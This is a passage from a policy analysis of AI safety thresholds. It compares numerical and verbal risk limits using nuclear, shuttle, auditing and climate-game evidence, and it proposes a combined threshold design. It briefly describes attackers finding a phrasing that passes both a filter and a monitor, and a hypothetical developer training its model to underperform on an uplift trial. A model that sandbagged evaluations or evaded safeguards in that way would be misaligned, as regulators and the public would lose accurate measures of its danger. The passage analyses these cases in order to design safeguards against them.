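Deliberate attacks also make a numerical limit harder to set. Both regulators left sabotage out of their numbers, but deliberate misuse is central to AI companies' thresholds for weapons and hacking. Unlike equipment failures, attackers look for a system's weakest point. A company might find that its filter misses one harmful request in 100 and that its monitoring misses one in 100 of those, and conclude that only one in 10,000 succeeds. That estimate holds for random requests, but someone who finds a phrasing that gets past both can use it every time.

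### What a limit on risk could still do

Experts from the nuclear and aviation industries discussed these problems with AI companies and researchers at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. According to the OECD's account, some participants thought numerical limits would be hard to set for AI because the systems are new and keep changing, so there is little data on past incidents, and because they are general-purpose, so their uses are hard to foresee. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people first discussed limits for it.

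The history supports the reply. A British nuclear official, F. R. Farmer, proposed a numerical criterion in 1967, but according to the NRC's history, no method for calculating the risk of an ordinary American reactor existed until 1975. The commission adopted its goals eleven years after that. Limits proposed before anyone could check them gave engineers a reason to develop the methods. But reactor engineers could begin with pumps, valves and pipes, whose failures were common enough to count. AI researchers have no equivalent list of parts, and a developer may release several successors to a model before anyone has studied it for as long as the NRC's trial lasted.

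Participants at the summit also warned against applying one standard to every kind of harm, because the evidence differs. Cybercrime is common and well documented, while loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's wishes, is a newer concern. A numerical limit might therefore become usable for some cyberattacks long before it does for loss of control.

Koessler and colleagues accept most of these objections but still want companies to write down numerical limits. They think a limit on risk is more principled than a limit on capability because it refers to the harm itself. It also lets a company compare different dangers in a common unit, such as expected deaths or financial damage. A company that states its thresholds only as capabilities may unknowingly tolerate a hundred times more risk from hacking than from biology, and misallocate its safety budget as a result. Setting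 the limit in advance also stops a company from seeing an estimate first and then deciding it is acceptable.

Their main argument against relying on such limits, and their reason for using them mainly to set capability thresholds, is that the estimates are poor. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence on who wants to mount an attack and which targets are vulnerable, so neither has all the information needed for an estimate. To set a threshold, a company would choose a risk limit, estimate A and p, and use the formula above to find the uplift at which the risk becomes unacceptable. The capability threshold would be the ability that produces that much uplift.

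This moves the uncertainty to an earlier stage without removing it, because a threshold for uplift is only as good as the guesses about how many people attempt attacks and how often they would succeed. But if a company published the guesses, others could dispute each one, and a government with better intelligence could correct them.

The NRC's limit on core melts is a partial precedent for this two-step approach. The commission's main objectives limited deaths, and its 1983 draft treated the core-melt limit as a subordinate check on the reactor itself. But engineers could roughly calculate the link between a core melt and deaths nearby, while the link between a model's score on a biology test and deaths in an epidemic is mostly a matter of expert opinion.

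Setting a numerical limit also means deciding how much benefit justifies a given danger. The maritime industry derived its ratio of benefit to deaths from aviation, using company revenue as a proxy for benefit to society. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because revenue leaves out benefits such as advances in basic science. Participants in Paris added that a precise probability can hide the value judgements behind it. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues think regulators, rather than companies, are the most legitimate people to set the limit.

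### Estimates of AI risk in numbers

Researchers have begun to produce the estimates that a numerical limit would need. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed attempts. It models nine kinds of cyberattack, each broken into steps. For each kind, the researchers estimated the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage a success causes. They then estimated how each quantity would change if the attackers had an AI model with a given score on two tests of hacking skill.

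Some of the estimates came from a Delphi study, in which experts give separate estimates, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The researchers also had language models act as experts. They combined the answers in a simulation that draws thousands of random values from the estimated ranges, which produces a range as well as a single figure. AI raised the estimated risk across the risk models. In some attacks it mainly made success more likely, and in others it made attackers faster or let them reach more targets.

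Unlike a test score, the method lets a reader trace which step produces the risk and which defence would reduce it. But it multiplies its estimates together, so their errors can compound. For example, each of the four quantities could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, with a central estimate of $100 million in yearly damage. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the range is about $11 million to $900 million. If the experts are too optimistic or too pessimistic about all four quantities, the result could be off by a factor of 81, and the range is about $1.2 million to $8.1 billion. Simulated experts built from similar language models seem especially likely to make the same mistakes.

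*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey that asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters to estimate the probability of biological attacks. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell to 0.4% if there were also safeguards on the models and on the sale of synthetic genetic material.

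These figures are at least a thousand times higher than the limits in other industries. The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% a year is an added risk of about one in 80. The loosest limit in the survey that Koessler and colleagues cite is one in a million, and it applies to accidents that kill 1,000 people rather than 100,000. Even with the safeguards, the added risk would be one in 1,000, a thousand times that limit. A regulator who believed both estimates would have to ban such models or accept far more risk from AI than from trucks that carry chemicals.

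The forecasts are too weak to support a ban. There has never been a confirmed deliberate epidemic on this scale, so nobody can check whether 0.3% is roughly right. On a question that is easier to check, most of the experts expected AI models to match the virologists only after 2030, but testing suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The forecasts are more useful for comparing the risk with and without safeguards. If the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, that is a good reason to adopt them whether the starting point is 0.3% or 0.03%.

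Medians also hide how much individuals disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), from the same institute, reports an exercise in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical spent eight weeks discussing the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. At the end, the median estimate was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% in the sceptical one. The organisers had picked people who disagreed, so the gap is wider than it would be in a random sample of experts, and the question is much broader than the risk from one model. But the medians still differed by a factor of more than 150 after the participants had read each other's arguments at length, so a company could get the answer it wanted by choosing whom to ask.

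### Managers, engineers and the Space Shuttle

A numerical limit stops a company from adjusting how much risk it considers acceptable, but Koessler and colleagues worry that it also gives the company a stronger reason to adjust its risk estimate. The company can use the uncertainty in that estimate to get the number it wants, "with an added veneer of plausibility".

NASA had numbers of this kind for the Space Shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* and its crew of seven in January 1986. *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), his appendix to the commission's report, reports that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle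 every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He asked what explained their "fantastic faith in the machinery".

Some of the estimates were based on data. A safety officer had studied about 2,900 flights of rockets with solid fuel, the type used in the shuttle's boosters, and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman accepted that mature rockets might fail only about 1 time in 50, and that very careful selection and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that the shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was necessarily close to 1. They were arguing from the need for the shuttle to be safe and gave no evidence of its safety.

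The estimates for the main engines differed in a similar way. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put the chance of an engine failure that would destroy the shuttle at 1 in 300, and the manufacturer's engineers put it at 1 in 10,000. NASA's management, to whom the Marshall engineers reported, put it at 1 in 100,000. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

NASA also misused a number about the rubber booster seals whose failure destroyed *Challenger*. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded one seal a third of the way through its radius. Tests had shown that a seal would fail only if the erosion went three times as deep, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected the seals to erode at all. The erosion was a sign of a problem the engineers did not understand, so they could not use it to calculate a safety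 margin.

The flight record could not have settled the argument before the accident. *Challenger* was lost on the shuttle's 25th mission. If the chance of losing a shuttle on each flight had been 1 in 100, the probability of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been 79%, compared with almost 100% if the managers were right. After the accident, the managers' figure was very hard to defend, since it implied only a 1-in-4,000 chance of any loss in 25 flights. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68, which is close to the engineers' estimate.

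Like NASA before the accident, AI developers have only a few years of operation, which fit a wide range of probabilities. Their managers also have a similar reason to prefer a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check companies' estimates or require outside assessors. They also suggest breaking a risk into steps and giving each to a different assessor. Someone who estimates only the chance that a group can obtain a pathogen does not know what the final figure will be, so they would find it harder to aim for a particular answer. The assessors could still share a bias, and whoever combines the steps would still see the total.

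The shuttle estimates show one way in which even an inaccurate number is more useful than a verbal description. If NASA's managers and engineers had all called the loss of a shuttle "very unlikely", nobody would have known that their views differed by a factor of a thousand. Feynman could compare the managers' figure with the record of other rockets, and anyone can now compare it with the shuttle's own record over 135 flights.

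## Do people keep further from danger under a vague rule or an exact one?

The wording of a limit can affect how close people go to it. On a road with a 70 mph limit, many drivers stay close to 70. If the sign said only "drive at a reasonable speed", a nervous driver might keep to 55 for fear of a fine, while one in a hurry might decide 85 was reasonable. Research on law, accounting and climate negotiations suggests that vagueness makes people more careful only when someone else will judge them and a wrong guess would have serious consequences. AI developers mostly judge themselves, and the penalties they face are often small.

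### Rules and standards

Legal scholars call a command a rule if lawmakers settle its content before people act, as with a speed limit, and a standard if a court settles its content afterwards, as with a duty to drive reasonably. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares their costs. A rule usually costs more to create, because lawmakers have to work out in advance what people should do. A standard usually costs more to use, because people have to work out what it requires before they act, and a court has to do so again when it judges them.

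If writing a rule costs $1 million more than writing a standard, and each decision costs $1,000 to settle under the rule and $10,000 under the standard, the rule becomes cheaper overall after about 111 decisions. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often in much the same form, while standards suit rare or varied ones. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with a rule than a standard because they can find out cheaply what it requires. A driver can read a speed limit sign, but few drivers would pay a lawyer to find out what speed is "reasonable" in the rain.

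The leading AI developers release only a few major models a year, and each differs from the last, which favours a vague standard. But the same threshold also affects many smaller decisions about each model, such as who may use it and how to protect it, and staff could make these faster with an exact rule.

Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes how detailed a law is from when it gets its content. When a court decides that 85 mph was unreasonable, later drivers know a little more about what "unreasonable" means. A phrase such as "significantly help" in an AI threshold also gets its content afterwards, but from the company that built the model, which can interpret the phrase differently for the next model.

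### How much vagueness makes a firm careful

Calfee and Craswell's *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985 working paper; journal version 1986) analysed how a firm behaves when it doesn't know where a court will draw the line. Uncertainty weakens the firm's incentive to comply, because the firm may go well past the intended line and still escape punishment. It also strengthens that incentive, because any extra caution lowers the chance of punishment. Either effect can outweigh the other.

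For example, suppose a firm gains 1 for each unit of some risky activity, up to a maximum of 20 units, and pays a fine of 20 if a court decides it went over a line at 10. If the firm carries out x units and F(x) is the probability that the court will find it over the line, its expected profit is

x − 20 × F(x)

One more unit is worth 1 to the firm, so the firm gains by adding it as long as it raises the probability of a fine by less than 5 percentage points, since 5% of the fine of 20 is 1. In the table, the court's line is assumed to follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation that depends on how vague the law is.

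| Standard deviation of the court's line | Activity the firm chooses | Chance of a fine | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact line) | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 2% | 7.5 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 8% | 4.2 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 17% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 20 | 84% | 3.2 |

With an exact line, the firm goes right up to it. With a little vagueness, the firm stops at 8 units, because beyond that point each extra unit raises the probability of a fine by more than 5 percentage points. With more vagueness it stops earlier, at about 5.2 units when the standard deviation is just under 5. As the standard deviation rises further, the firm moves closer to the line again, and at a standard deviation of about 6 it jumps from about 5.5 units to the maximum of 20. With a standard deviation of 10, no single unit raises the probability of a fine by more than 4 points, so the firm never has a reason to stop. Even if it did nothing,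 it would have a 16% chance of a fine.

The size of the fine matters as much as the wording. With the standard deviation at 10, doubling the fine to 40 would cut the firm's activity from 20 units to 0.3. With a fine of only 5, the firm would choose 20 units even under an exact limit, because it would keep 15 after paying.

The example also shows that a regulator can get the same caution from an exact line. A vague line around 10 with a standard deviation of 1 holds the firm to 8 units and leaves it an expected profit of 7.5. An exact line at 8 would also hold it to 8 units but leave it a profit of 8, so both sides should prefer the exact line. Baker and Raskolnikov similarly write in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that large, well-advised companies lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and will accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear.

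Calfee and Craswell also found that the effect of uncertainty depends on the penalty. If a firm that crosses the line has to pay for all the harm it caused, uncertainty about where the line is can make it either too careful or not careful enough. If it pays only for the extra harm beyond the line, uncertainty can only make it less careful, because a slight violation costs almost nothing and the firm gains little by leaving a margin. Anthropic's 2026 policy is closer to the second kind of penalty, since a model that crosses a weapons threshold mainly requires protections much like those the company already applies.

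They also found that firms are most likely to take too little care when the right amount of care would reduce the risk almost to zero. Near that point the expected harm is small, so if the penalty equals the harm, a firm has little to lose by taking slightly less care. Many AI thresholds concern risks of this sort, where the acceptable probability is tiny.

All of this assumes that an outside court decides. A developer that judges its own models does not face the same uncertainty, because it decides the verdict itself. It loses this reason to keep a margin unless it expects someone else to disagree with its verdict and penalize it.

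### What auditors let their clients do

Accounting is a good place to look for this behaviour, because companies prepare their own accounts and pay the auditors who check them. Accountants call any official accounting requirement a "standard", whether it is exact or vague. An American standard on leases, for example, required a company to record a lease much like a purchase if it covered 75% or more of the property's estimated economic life. Another required a company to record a likely loss once it could be "reasonably estimated".

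Hackenbrack and Nelson (1996), in *Auditors' Incentives and Their Application of Financial Accounting Standards*, gave experienced auditors a case that depended on whether an amount could be "reasonably estimated". For some auditors, answering yes would justify the aggressive accounting the client wanted, while for others it would justify the conservative treatment. The researchers also varied engagement risk, the danger a client poses to its auditor, for instance through lawsuits.

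Auditors allowed the aggressive accounting when the risk was moderate and required the conservative accounting when it was high, interpreting the vague phrase to fit each time. They became careful when a mistake could hurt them, and the vague phrase alone did not have that effect. Similarly, the firm in the example stops at 0.3 units instead of 20 when the fine doubles.

The best evidence on exact accounting standards comes from a survey by Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley, who asked 253 audit managers and partners about their clients' attempts to make earnings look better or worse than they should. The auditors described 515 attempts and said whether they had made the client correct the accounts. *Behavioral Evidence on the Effects of Principles- and Rules-Based Standards* (Nelson, 2002) reviews the results, which depended on whether the client had arranged a transaction in advance to satisfy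 the standard.

| | Client had arranged the transaction to fit | Client had not |
|---|---|---|
| Exact standard | Auditors seldom required a correction, because the client could show that it complied | Auditors often required a correction, because they could point to the rule |
| Imprecise standard | Few cases, since arranging a transaction costs money and might not satisfy the auditor | Many cases, which auditors often accepted |

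An exact standard helps whichever side has prepared for it. Under the lease standard, a company renting a machine with a ten-year life could sign for seven years and four months, or 73% of its life, and keep the machine off its balance sheet. Auditors were usually reluctant to object to such leases, even where the standard warned that its criteria did not apply in every case. But when a client had overlooked an exact rule, the auditor could point to it and insist that the client follow it. In another survey Nelson cites, of 93 audit partners, unambiguous standards strengthened auditors in negotiations with clients.

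The survey covers only the attempts that auditors noticed and were willing to describe, so it can't show which kind of standard led to more misleading accounts overall. In those attempts, companies facing an exact standard got too close to the limit by redesigning the transaction to stay just inside it, while those facing an imprecise one did so by arguing about what it meant.

Making a standard stricter does not always help either. Nelson describes an experiment by Cuccia and colleagues in which professional tax preparers had to meet a more demanding standard before taking a client's side. They interpreted the evidence more generously, and their decisions were as aggressive as under the looser standard. Anthropic's threshold of a doubling in AI progress has a similar problem, because most of the judgement still goes into estimating the progress.

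### Staying at 49 employees

The same behaviour appears with simple numerical thresholds, such as the 50 employees at which many French labour laws begin to apply. The economists Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen analysed records of French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found many more firms just below 50 employees, and many fewer just above, than they would expect from the general pattern of firm sizes. They estimated that the laws cost firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour.

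When a law takes effect at 50 employees, a firm with 49 fully complies but leaves no margin. This is harmless because hiring a fiftieth person isn't dangerous. But if an exact AI threshold were close to a real danger, having every developer just below it would be a serious problem. Regulators can allow for this by setting the threshold well below where they think the danger begins, although they have to know roughly where that is.

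### Groups that don't know where the catastrophe begins

Regulators often don't know where the danger begins. Neither do AI developers, and a disaster caused by one could hurt them all. Researchers who study climate negotiations have tested how groups behave in this position.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on chips for the group, with the first ten costing €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost about €15. Before buying, the students could propose a group target and pledge an amount, but neither was binding.

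When the students knew that the group needed 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. Half of these 20 groups knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and this made no difference. When the students knew only that the number of chips needed was between 100 and 200, the loss was certain in 16 of 20 groups and at least 80% likely in the other four. These groups bought about half as many chips as the groups that knew the exact number, although they had proposed higher targets.

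The students could cooperate without knowing how bad the catastrophe would be, but not without knowing what point would trigger it. Lawmakers regulating AI have mostly put numbers on the size of the harm and left companies to work out which AI abilities would make it likely.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then varied how uncertain the threshold was. A student who buys one fewer expensive chip saves €1 and gives up €0.05, a net gain of €0.95. If the uncertain range is 10 chips wide and the group is buying just enough to be safe, the missing chip raises the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Catastrophe costs the student €15, so the average loss is €1.50 and buying the chip is worthwhile. If the range is 20 chips wide, the average loss is only €0.75, so the student does better by not buying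 it. Buying stops being worthwhile when the range is wider than 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 16 chips.

| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The calculation is much like that of the firm facing a fine, because both compare the gain from going one unit further with the rise in the probability of a penalty. The results broadly fit the prediction. The six groups in the second row that were not certain to avoid catastrophe each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly, so they are probably the same groups counted again rather than independent confirmation.

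*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a separate experiment in which 240 people in Australia played in groups of six over ten rounds. Each player could contribute up to $40 and lost 90% of what remained if the group's total fell short of a threshold. When groups knew the threshold was $120, 90% of them reached it. When they knew only that it was between $0 and $240, 30% contributed at least $120.

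Other groups began with the same uncertainty and got better information halfway through. Among those who learned that the threshold was between $108 and $132, 70% reached $120. With ten groups in each condition, the improvement over 30% was not statistically significant. Only 20% reached $132, the amount that guaranteed safety. Groups may therefore still fall short of a safe level when better information arrives late, as test results on AI models often do.

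The uncertainty in these experiments is about nature, and a regulator can't remove it by writing a number into a law. A threshold of 10²⁵ training operations is exact, but nobody knows whether models become dangerous there. A number can still help rivals cooperate, because each can see whether the others have kept to it. In the experiments, people usually kept their pledges when the threshold was known and rarely did when the range was widest. For climate, the researchers suggest a penalty that people impose on one another. They point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries outside it.

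The games also left out conditions that AI companies face. The students were anonymous and equal, played for small sums, and knew the exact range of their uncertainty. AI developers disagree about the size of the danger and would gain enormously from being first. Both differences should make cooperation harder than it was in the laboratory.

### Drifting towards a boundary

The experiments lasted an hour or two, but organisations work near dangers for years. In 1997 the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed a model of how they have accidents without anyone deciding to take a large risk. He pictured an organisation's daily work as moving around inside a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if it crosses one, gives its staff more work than they can manage if it crosses another, and has accidents if it crosses the third.

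Managers cut costs to keep the work away from bankruptcy, and staff find quicker ways to do their jobs to keep it away from overload. Both pressures move the work towards the third boundary. People can see bankruptcy and overload approaching in the accounts and in their own tiredness, but they usually can't see the third boundary until they have crossed it, partly because a well-designed system has several defences and still works when one is gone.

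The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, one of Rasmussen's cases, capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The crew were under pressure to sail on time, and the company's ships had sailed with open doors before without capsizing, which made the practice look safer than it was.

AI developers work under similar pressures. Rivals' releases push them to shorten testing, and staff have to finish evaluations before a launch date. OpenAI's hacking tests followed the same pattern in 2026. They were running again in July despite the warning signs staff saw in May.

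A vague threshold does very little to stop this drift, because a company can loosen its interpretation slightly each time without breaking its word. Suppose each developer accepts 10% more danger than the most permissive rival did for its last model. After seven releases, the industry accepts almost twice as much danger as it did at first, though every company can truthfully say it stayed close to normal practice. Lawyers may add to the drift. *Probabilistic Compliance*, an analysis of how firms respond to unclear law, concludes that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time. It suggests that a regulator can respond by clarifying the law or restating that it is unclear.

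The danger depends mainly on the most permissive developer, since one developer can cause a disaster alone. If five developers interpret a vague rule independently and their errors average to zero, the most lenient of them will still usually be too lenient. Differences in interpretation therefore make the public less safe even when developers as a group are not biased.

A company can't drift past an exact threshold without either breaking it or rewriting it, and outsiders can see both. This slows the drift but doesn't stop it. xAI broke its limit on lying and later deleted it, and Anthropic dropped several of its early figures. An exact threshold also doesn't keep developers from moving right up to it. They will tend to gather just below it, and if regulators have set it too high, all of them could be taking unacceptable risks while obeying the rule.

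Rasmussen thought that organisations should make the boundary visible and teach people to work safely near it. He was less hopeful about safety campaigns, because the pressure they create ends with the campaign. By this reasoning, a threshold is most useful when it warns staff before they reach the danger. An exact line does this only if the quantity it measures gets closer to the limit as the danger grows. The score on OpenAI's hacking test did not, since the agents broke into Hugging Face without improving their score.

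### When there is little to lose

The accounting studies are probably the closest match to AI thresholds. Auditors judge the same clients repeatedly, interpret vague phrases for themselves and have a commercial reason to approve what they review. AI companies are in the same position, with the added problem that they usually judge their own work. The findings on rivalry also apply, because a developer that holds back can lose customers to one that doesn't.

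The findings that vague rules make people more cautious transfer much less well, because they depend on a large penalty. In California, a developer that breaks SB 53 faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Releasing a leading model a few months earlier could bring in hundreds of times that. Such a developer resembles the firm in the worked example that faces a fine of 5 and ignores even an exact line. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum is $300 million, which is enough to make it consider where the regulator might draw the line.

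A catastrophe would itself penalize the developer that caused it, but most of the loss would fall on people outside the company. In the climate game, if each student lost €5 instead of €15, cooperation should survive an uncertain range of only about 5 chips instead of 16. A developer that expects to bear a small share of the harm likewise needs to know much more precisely where the danger is before it has a selfish reason to hold back.

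When developers write their own safety thresholds, larger penalties for breaking them also give developers a reason to choose vaguer words. California's law lets the state's attorney general penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own published safety framework. A company that has promised to keep a test score below 50% can be caught at 52%, but it is hard to prove that a company misjudged whether its model would "significantly help" someone.

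## Can one threshold use both words and numbers?

A threshold can describe a danger in words and add a measured value at which staff should act, as aviation and nuclear regulators do. This becomes difficult when the measurement doesn't match the description, and AI developers have already used judgement to override the number in such cases. Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 although its trial result was in the acceptable range, and xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 although its score exceeded the limit on lying.

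A drafter can settle such disagreements in advance by choosing one of two rules. Either a model crosses the threshold only if the number and the description both put it over, or one of them is enough. Suppose that a panel applying the description misses 30% of dangerous models, that a test misses 20%, and that each wrongly flags 10% of harmless models. If their errors are independent, the results are:

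| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Panel only | 30% | 10% |
| Test only | 20% | 10% |
| Both must put the model over | 44% | 1% |
| Either is enough | 6% | 19% |

If the same staff choose the test and write the judgement, the errors won't be independent, so using both will help less than the table suggests. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists the use of several kinds of threshold together as an open question. A company that has not chosen a rule in advance can choose one after seeing both results.

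### Warning signs below a threshold in words

Anthropic's 2023 policy described each dangerous ability in words and called for tests that a model would trigger before it had that ability. The board approved the tests in advance, and the company aimed for a sixfold margin in effective compute between triggering a test and having the ability. If staff test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a model that narrowly avoids triggering the warning at one test will trigger it at the next. Its effective compute would then have to grow by another factor of 1.5 before it had the dangerous ability.

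With this design, staff expect the test to go off before a model meets the description, and they use the time in between to prepare safeguards. If the test goes off far too early, they may stop taking it seriously. It is more dangerous if a model meets the description without triggering the test, because then nothing prompts anyone to look. In either case, the company decides what to do.

Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in 2024, partly because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. In 2023, it had promised to define the next level of danger, with "warning sign evaluations", before training models at the current level. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the policy in force when Opus 4 came out described the next level's abilities in words but did not include the detailed tests. A company spokesperson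 called the 2023 policy outdated.

Anthropic has not entirely abandoned the idea. In its current policy, it says it might make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards.

A related design, which the Frontier Model Forum calls an outcome-based threshold, starts with a result that the company will not tolerate. The company lists threat scenarios in which someone could use a model to cause that result, then tests whether its model could "uniquely enable" any of them. When a test becomes too easy, staff can replace it without changing the scenario. But under the word "uniquely", a company could clear a very dangerous model because a competitor's model would enable the same attack.

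### Pairing a danger with a safeguard

Stelling and colleagues look for paired indicators, taken from the paper by Campos and colleagues, that link the level of danger to how well the safeguards must work.

The formula for added yearly risk from attempts (A), their chance of success without AI (p) and uplift (u) then gains a fourth factor, the fraction m of attackers whom the safeguards fail to stop:

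A × p × (u − 1) × m

To keep the risk constant, m has to fall as u rises. If a company accepts safeguards that miss 8% of attackers when the model doubles their chances, it must cut that to 2% when the model multiplies their chances by five, because u − 1 has gone from 1 to 4. If it can't, Stelling and colleagues think it should pause development or deployment until it can. They also want a safety margin on the values and repeated checks on the safeguards. Attackers may learn to get round a filter that missed 2% of them in January, so that it misses 6% in June. The company would then be in breach even though its model had not changed, which could not happen under a threshold on capability alone.

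Outsiders can easily check whether a company has met both values, but they will have more trouble checking the risk model that connects them, which the company builds itself. If attackers use a route that the risk model leaves out, the company can meet both values while the danger grows. A description of the harm would give critics grounds to object, but a company can set both values without writing one.

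### Strong arguments and tiers

Since February 2026 Anthropic's policy has asked developers for "a strong argument" that their safeguards suffice. The company says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Test results are part of the evidence for the argument, and if one points to danger, staff can explain why it should not count. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the explanation is good enough. This lets them consider evidence that nobody anticipated, but it also means that no test result is defined in advance as enough to defeat the argument.

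Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose a way to make such arguments stricter. Regulators would require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their tests, including that they have considered all the important threats, that the test tasks resemble the real ones, and that the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. A developer that couldn't justify them would have to stop development. Barnett and Thiergart think developers currently can't justify many of these assumptions, so a regulator who adopted the proposal now would probably have to halt a good deal of work, which few governments seem ready to do.

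Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies set measurable thresholds as tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the company's current model, to keep scores from becoming uninformative, as happened in Anthropic's biology tests. The company also sets criteria, including a safety margin, for deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and should proceed only if it is.

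A model's tier therefore depends on a measurement, but whether the risk in that tier is acceptable depends on a written justification. A company whose model reaches a worrying tier can argue that its safeguards are sufficient. The EU's AI Office can reject that justification because it supervises compliance with the AI Act, whereas no outside body can reject Anthropic's strong arguments.

### Rewriting "significantly help"

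The table rewrites the biological half of Anthropic's threshold for known weapons as a combined threshold. The values in the last column are invented.

| Element | Anthropic's version | Combined version |
|---|---|---|
| Population | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | The same people, with under two weeks of laboratory experience and a day's training in using AI |
| Task | Making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | Harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills, which the judge picks from a larger secret set |
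| Baseline | None stated | The internet and a named downloadable AI model from 2023 |
| Indicator value | "Significantly" | The model doubles the average score on the tasks |
| Safety margin | None stated | Safeguards apply from a ratio of 1.5 |
| Burden of proof | None stated | The developer must show that the whole 95% interval for the ratio is below 1.5 |
| Expiry date | None | End of 2028, after which every new model counts as over the threshold until the judge approves new values |
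| Outside judge | None who can decide | A body that developers neither choose nor pay |

The original description stays in force alongside the numbers. A developer that fails to show a ratio below 1.5 must apply the safeguards. If the developer does show this, its model is presumed to be under the threshold, but the judge can still find, with published reasons, that the model significantly helps people make weapons.

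Participants get a day's training because novices in earlier trials used AI poorly, and real attackers may be more practised. The baseline model is downloadable so that anyone can repeat the comparison after companies have retired their 2023 models. The best downloadable models of that year were weaker than the best commercial ones, so using one as the baseline will probably overstate the uplift a little.

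The interval allows for chance differences between the participants, and the margin allows for things the trial can't measure, such as better tools that appear afterwards. The expiry date also needs a strict default, because developers would gain by delaying agreement on new values if the threshold simply lapsed at the end of 2028.

### Three models under both versions

If a model multiplies novices' scores by 4, with an interval from 3 to 5.3, it crosses the threshold under either version, since nobody could reasonably deny that this is significant help. The combined version may even be easy to apply here, because a developer that expects its model to cross the threshold can skip the trial and put the safeguards in place.

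A borderline model has a ratio of 1.4 and an interval from 1.1 to 1.8. Under Anthropic's wording, the staff could call this help significant or not. Under the combined version, the model needs safeguards because the top of the interval, 1.8, is above 1.5. Without the margin, the model would have passed, because the developer would only have had to show that the ratio was below 2. A bigger trial probably wouldn't help the developer much, because if the estimate stayed at 1.4, it would take about 13 times as many participants to bring the top of the interval below 1.5.

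Suppose a developer games the trial by finding out some of the likely tasks and training its model to give poor help with them. The trial then produces a ratio of 1.1, with an interval from 0.9 to 1.3, and a purely numerical threshold would clear the model. Under Anthropic's wording, the developer wouldn't need to cheat, because it could decide that the help was not significant.

Under the combined version, the secret set of tasks makes cheating harder, and the judge can consider other evidence if cheating happens anyway. For example, the model might match models with a ratio of 3 on virology questions. The judge could then order a new trial or find that the model meets the description. This works only if the judge sees this evidence and is willing to act on it. If the developer had picked a compliant judge, the combined version would be no better than a number alone.

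Trials would need to be much larger to clear a useless model reliably. The models in the large laboratory trial of 2025 would need safeguards, because the interval for their uplift extended far above 1.5. But in a trial with that precision, even a useless model with a measured ratio of exactly 1 would have an interval reaching almost 1.9. Bringing the upper end below 1.5 would take about 370 participants instead of 153, and a useless model would still fail half the time by chance. Giving it a four-in-five chance of passing would take about 750.

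The combined version would therefore put safeguards on many harmless models. A drafter could reduce the problem by exempting models that do badly on cheap knowledge tests, or by grading partial progress on each task, which would narrow the interval without a larger trial. Raising the trigger to 2 would also help but would remove the safety margin.

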